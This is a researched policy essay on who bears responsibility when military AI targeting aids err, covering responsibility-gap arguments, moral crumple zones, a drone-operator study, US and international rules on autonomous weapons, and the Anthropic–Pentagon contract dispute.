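The larger problem is finding a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and state immunity generally keeps one country's courts from judging what another country's forces did in war. Iran filed a case about Flight 655 and argued in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990) that the airliner had been on a scheduled flight inside an air corridor. The two governments settled before the judges ruled.

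The families would not do better in US courts. In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit held that judges were competent to hear a claim about a warship's mistake, even from enemy civilians. But Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat in time of war, which the court took to include undeclared wars. The immunity applied "whether those selecting the target act wisely or foolishly". The judges thought Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make crews hesitate in battle. They also saw little sense in compensating a few victims of carelessness when armed forces deliberately harm so many others in war.

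Compensation therefore usually depends on negotiation. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Iraq apologised for hitting the Stark and paid $27 million. That is about $730,000 for each sailor killed, roughly three times the average the United States later paid for each Iranian who died on Flight 655. The difference probably reflects the two governments' bargaining power more than the families' losses. The US payment came without an admission of liability, so it helped the families but gave them no explanation.

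### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour. For an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator answers for misuse. But experience can lead a learning machine to behave in ways that its makers did not program and its operator cannot foresee. If neither had enough control, blaming either would be unjust. Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap in responsibility or give up such machines, and he did not consider giving them up realistic.

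In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He said that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for each death. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered three candidates for blame. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the weapon could choose badly. The commander did not choose the target, and the more independent the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

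Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. In the ferry case a person approved the shot, so his argument needs changes to apply here. Wood and colleagues warn against taking an objection to one type of military AI and applying it to all the others. A decision-support system creates a similar problem only if the approving officer had no realistic way to notice the error.

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders remain responsible because they choose to use the system. An officer who orders artillery fire cannot predict where each shell will land, but answers for firing near a village. A commander who uses software knowing that it mislabels one ferry in 200 has likewise accepted a risk, and others can judge whether it was worth taking. This argument works well for known faults. But if no reasonable test would have found the fault, the commander took a reasonable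 risk that ended badly. Supporters of this reply would call that an accident, like a brake that fails despite proper maintenance, and say that nobody has to be blamed for it. Sparrow would not accept this, because he thinks that deliberate killing in war requires a person who can answer for it.

Another reply is that a state can answer for harm without any individual being guilty, by paying compensation, apologising and changing its procedures. For the families in the ferry case, that may matter more than a court-martial. But taxpayers fund the compensation, so the people who ignored the test report may have no more reason to take the next one seriously.

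The third reply is that the supposed gap is a lack of evidence and of will. In the ferry case, people knew about the fault, decided not to warn the ships, and wrote the 10 km rule. Many of the real cases are similar. An analyst had noticed changes at the school in Minab years before the strike, and exercises had exposed Patriot's identification problems before the war. The people who could have acted were ordinary officials, and institutions then kept the findings secret or declined to punish anyone.

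One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether investigators with access to every record could name the people who acted unreasonably. If they could, the problem was missing evidence or a lack of will to use it. If not, the case would be closer to the one Matthias described. The publicly documented failures of decision-support systems look mostly like problems of evidence and will, though this could change if learned models start to make more errors that no one had warned about.

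### Blame for the nearest person

Sometimes one person gets too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

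One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the panel's design. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that the automation had helped to put them in a position where such errors were likely.

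The watch officer on the frigate is in a similar position. The officer's name is on the approval, and the 40 seconds before the shot are easy to describe to the public. The training images were chosen years earlier in an office, and it takes an expert to explain why that choice mattered.

The Navy's inquiry into the attack on the Stark blamed the captain and crew. It found that the captain had failed to recognise the threat, that sailors had not kept a proper watch, and that weapons had not been ready. The captain later joined the families in blaming Phalanx. Because the case never went to trial, no court weighed the two explanations. The captain may have been a moral crumple zone, a careless officer, or some of both.

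Elish's argument rests on a few selected accidents, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. The person nearest the accident is sometimes the one most at fault. Criticism also does not always lead to punishment. In the Vincennes case, the Pentagon withdrew the only formal censure. Her account is most useful as a warning to investigators not to stop once they have found an operator's error.

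### Do people feel responsible when the AI leaves them no choice?

An operator may be blamed for harm without feeling at all responsible for it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of options an AI leaves open affects the operator's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. The participants were not drone experts, and they supervised a self-flying delivery drone, which is a civilian task.

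Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each one, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, this left six, four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

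People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so having some choice seemed to matter more than the number of options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's summary reports the same for the AI's responsibility, but its detailed results show a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

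The one-option group also chose faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising because the only option left was the right one. Cutting six options to two brought no significant improvement. The AI therefore improved performance only when it left people no real choice. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

No action in the last round could have saved the drone, yet people with several options felt more responsible for the crash. They may have felt this way because they had a choice, rather than because they had any power over the result. Another possible explanation is that they had more chances to crash a drone through their own mistakes in earlier rounds, which may have affected their answers at the end.

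The study measured feelings in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, so it is weak evidence about a naval officer with a missile. It also did not measure whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully. But it suggests that an officer whose screen offers only "fire" and "reject" may feel like a bystander, and that designers might restore the feeling of responsibility by adding a third button that gives the officer no more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as human oversight.

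### The records an inquiry needs

Investigators can divide the blame fairly only if they can reconstruct what the software did and what the officer saw. In the ferry case they would need at least the following.

| Record | Example from the frigate | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The raw radar data, infrared video and radio signals | Whether anyone could have recognised a ferry from them |
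| Model version and settings | The version installed that night and the score it needed to label a missile boat | Whether the test report describes the same software |
| Display | A recording of the officer's screen | Whether the officer could see the score, the video or any warning |
| Time taken | When the label appeared, what the officer opened, and when the officer approved | Whether the officer really had 40 seconds |
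| Alternatives refused | A radio call that the software listed and the officer rejected, and any options that the software had removed | Whether the officer had a real choice |

With the inputs and the exact version, investigators can run the software again and change one thing at a time. If they add a working transponder signal and the label is still "missile boat", the broken transponder probably didn't cause the error. If the label changes to "ferry" when they replace the night video with a daytime recording of the same vessel, the lack of night images in training is the likely cause. Investigators can't settle this by testing a later, retrained version. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so investigators may need the random settings from that night or many repeated runs.

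The ship's records cover only the minutes around the shot, when the officer was making the decisions. An inquiry that relied on them alone would tend to blame the officer, as Elish would expect. Investigators also need the test report, the list of people who received it, the contract and the reasons for buying the software. One of the Pentagon's AI principles already calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The Government Contractor advises companies to expect contracts that spell out a system's error rates and limitations, which would make it harder for either side to claim later that it hadn't been told.

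Keeping records can also encourage officers to defer to the software. An officer who rejects a correct warning and loses the ship leaves clear evidence of a personal mistake, while one who approves a wrong recommendation can point to the software's recommendation as an excuse. If the Navy uses the logs mainly to find someone to punish, officers may decide that agreeing with the software is safer for their careers. Reviewing a random sample of approvals as closely as the refusals would reduce this incentive.

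The crew, the developer and the procurement office may have reasons to want some records to disappear. The ship should therefore automatically send copies to an office that reports to none of them. That office could let a judge with a security clearance read the secret parts and give the families a summary, so that secrecy would not have to block every inquiry.

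## Which rules cover these systems

If an army installs the same vehicle-recognition model in the gunsight of an armed robot and in the software of an analyst who nominates targets, the model will make similar mistakes in both places. Under US policy, the robot needs weapons testing, a legal review and possibly the approval of three senior officials, but the analyst's software only has to meet the general rules for buying software and some broad principles on AI.

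The law of armed conflict applies in both cases because it governs attacks, whatever tools people use to plan them. But its duty to verify targets falls on people who are about to use force and often have little time. The rules that could stop a bad system years earlier mostly depend on whether the system counts as a weapon.

### What the Pentagon requires of a weapon

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. When the department reissued the directive, a Pentagon official pointed out that it does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

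Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how the operator describes the target. A drone told to attack one particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but a drone told to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley is autonomous, because under the directive a type of tank is not a "specific target group".

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its display must make clear which steps the operator has to take and whether the system is working properly. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, which troops could not do with the radar in DARPA's 1983 example.

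Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, which has two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and a full legal review.

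If a later version differs "substantially" in its algorithms, targets or surroundings, it has to go through both stages again. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so a program office that often retrains a model can treat each change as too small to qualify.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment rather than people. The second exemption appears to cover Aegis in its automatic mode and Patriot, despite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

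The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 defence act added a requirement to notify Congress of such waivers, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

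The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite and asked what protections there would be if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

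### When software that picks targets counts as a weapon

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes several tasks that decision-support software also does, such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them. The directive applies when a Patriot battery's computer does these tasks, but probably not when Maven does them at a headquarters, because Maven doesn't launch anything and officials can class it as something other than a weapon system.

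Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this distinction in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that strike decisions increasingly happen in the software that directs drones, so the software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would close a gap, because a network that assigns targets to a hundred simple drones has more influence over who dies than any single drone.

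Their definition would still leave out Maven as long as a person approves each target. They also write that the directive should cover any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader and could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower approach would cover software that identifies or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, regardless of who launches the attack.

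If the Pentagon classed Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon, Maven would still be exempt from the senior review. But it would need realistic testing, and the staff who use it would have to be able to check its data sources. The requirement for checkable sources could have helped with the outdated entry for the Minab school.

War on the Rocks points out that a physical weapon is easier to restrict than a judgement within a longer process. An official can require tests before the Navy buys a missile. It is less clear when to test a general-purpose chatbot that an analyst uses to identify a ship's cargo, even though nobody bought it for targeting.

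### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom and China are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policies. One of these, Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

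It is unsettled whether advisory software falls under Article 36. One argument for excluding it is that software injures nobody until a person acts on its output, and armies have never sent maps or binoculars for legal review. But the treaty also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare, and a headquarters that uses a ranking program to go from choosing ten targets a day to choosing a thousand has arguably adopted a new method. This argument for inclusion is stronger for software built to nominate targets than for a program that translates radio messages.

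Reviewing such software is harder than reviewing a bomb. A lawyer can compare a bomb's blast radius with its intended use, but whether a target list is lawful depends on the databases behind it, the model's error rate in the region where it is used, and the time staff have to check the list. Approval based on one set of data is weak evidence that the software would be lawful with another. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews, so other countries cannot see what they accept as lawful.

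The line between a weapon and other equipment already affects how closely the Pentagon reviews a system. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the purchase of defences against drones. It called for lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and exempted equipment such as passive sensors from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. Ten days may be enough to review a simple net launcher. A passive sensor would get less scrutiny, even though one that mistakes a small aircraft for a drone can lead to a death just as a faulty launcher can.

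### Rules for software that only advises

The Pentagon's AI principles apply to advisory software as well as weapons. A 2021 memo added six tenets, including testing and monitoring systems in use. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after its release. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

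Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to show how common these problems are. But the GAO's review director, Alissa Czyz, noted that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. A program office that ignores them may therefore face no consequences.

A binding instruction that took effect in September 2026 covers software across the Department of War, including national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-written change that affects safety. These requirements should catch some programming errors, but not wrong entries in a database.

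The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. In it, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. That may be true of software that drafts supply orders, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. But a month leaves little time to learn how a new model's mistakes in targeting differ from the old one's.

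Other rules apply to civilian harm, whether or not the tool involved was a weapon. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and investigate civilian casualties, and federal law requires it to run a centre for this work. But according to Military Times, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found in May 2026 that the program had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International has proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to each incident. Such a requirement would cover targeting software as well as drones, but meeting it would take the investigators and records that the department has been losing.

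A draft defence bill would turn some of the Pentagon's policies into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished in June 2026, would require records of the data and logic behind target selection and a central log of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid using it to choose nuclear targets. Even if Congress drops these provisions, they could return next year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill they are largely based on, is in line to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

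Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs together. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) explains that the president can create the command alone but may need Congress to give it its own budget and buying powers. The command would not change what the directive requires. It could make testing more consistent by replacing several buyers with one. But its main task is to get drones into service quickly, so it may have a reason to keep testing short.

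### The Anthropic dispute

A company can also limit military use through its contract. Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside Maven, did not allow the Pentagon to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, arguing that its models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Pentagon officials replied that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

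In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

The June presidential memorandum went further by requiring contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The ban on unapproved changes could make systems safer by stopping suppliers from replacing a tested model with an untested one. But a supplier might also have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault.

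Both sides had a reasonable concern. A chief executive who disapproves of a war should not be able to switch off a ship's software in battle. But if the government rejects every limit that isn't already law, a company that knows its product is unreliable can only refuse to sell it. Contracts are also a weak substitute for public rules because they bind one supplier, may be secret, and don't stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model elsewhere.

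Anthropic's two limits would not have ruled out decision support, which was the reported use of Claude in the Iran war.

### British and Chinese rules

The United Kingdom's main rules on military AI cover advisory software as well as weapons. A 2022 policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the Pentagon's. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, applies to AI across the department and requires its organisations to name a senior person responsible for using it properly. Under British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser separately considers whether it would be wise. Software that speeds up the legal assessment doesn't help the policy adviser decide whether, for example, it would be wise to strike someone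 who is taking part in secret ceasefire talks.

China told other governments in a 2021 position paper that weapons should remain under human control. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, the ban would cover almost no weapons, because a designer could avoid it by adding an off switch. The proposal also leaves out advisory software. China publishes little about how its armed forces review autonomous weapons or advisory software, so its practice is hard to compare with its diplomatic positions.

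### Declarations that cover advice as well as weapons

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree to test AI for clearly defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and train personnel to resist automation bias. These commitments would address many of the failures described in earlier sections, but they are not legally binding and nobody checks whether states keep them.

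Support for such declarations may be weakening. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts all others. For decision-support software, it mainly recommends precautions. It wants people to make the legal judgements, armed forces to limit the tasks they give to the software, and users to have the training and time to question its output. These requests are sensible, but a treaty could hardly specify how much time an officer needs.

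The table shows how far the main rules reach.

| Rule | Self-driving vehicle | Pilot aid | Battle management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Any attack it is used for | Any attack it is used for | Any attack it is used for |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if armed | If it helps select or engage targets; probably not for collision avoidance | A ship's weapon controls, but probably not headquarters software |
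| Article 36 | If armed | If it forms part of a weapon | A ship's weapon controls; disputed for headquarters software |
| 2023 political declaration (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planned Geneva agreement | If it is an autonomous weapon | If it is an autonomous weapon | If it can attack without approval |

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting an international agreement on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has two years to write it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on a weaker term than "negotiate" in the mandate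 because some delegations objected to that word.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It is better than another two years of discussion without a text, but it commits nobody to a treaty. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon, while the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, names Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries as leading the push for a treaty within a year.

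Supporters of binding rules argue that machines should not choose which people to kill, and that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for an attacker to judge their effects. They also fear that the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said that criminals and other non-state groups could buy or build them. A treaty could reduce the number of factories making parts and software for these weapons, even though it wouldn't bind criminals.

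States that oppose a ban say the existing law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon. They also argue that more precise weapons may spare civilians, and that a ban would restrict only the countries that obey it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 m. If a person picked the target first, the US directive would treat such a drone as semi-autonomous, but another country might want it banned.

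The hardest problem for a treaty is verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for human approval before attacking, and a software update can change that overnight. This is a good but not decisive reason to doubt that a treaty would prevent all cheating. States could still agree to keep records of each attack, and public rules would give allies and courts a standard to apply when a weapon hits the wrong people.

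States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority vote. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left the same convention's consensus process and signed their own treaty in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the use of landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have similar limits if the main producers don't join.

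Even a strong treaty might not restrict most of the targeting software described in earlier sections. A state could comply by having an officer approve every strike while software finds the targets, ranks them and writes the summaries, whether or not approval gave the officer real control.
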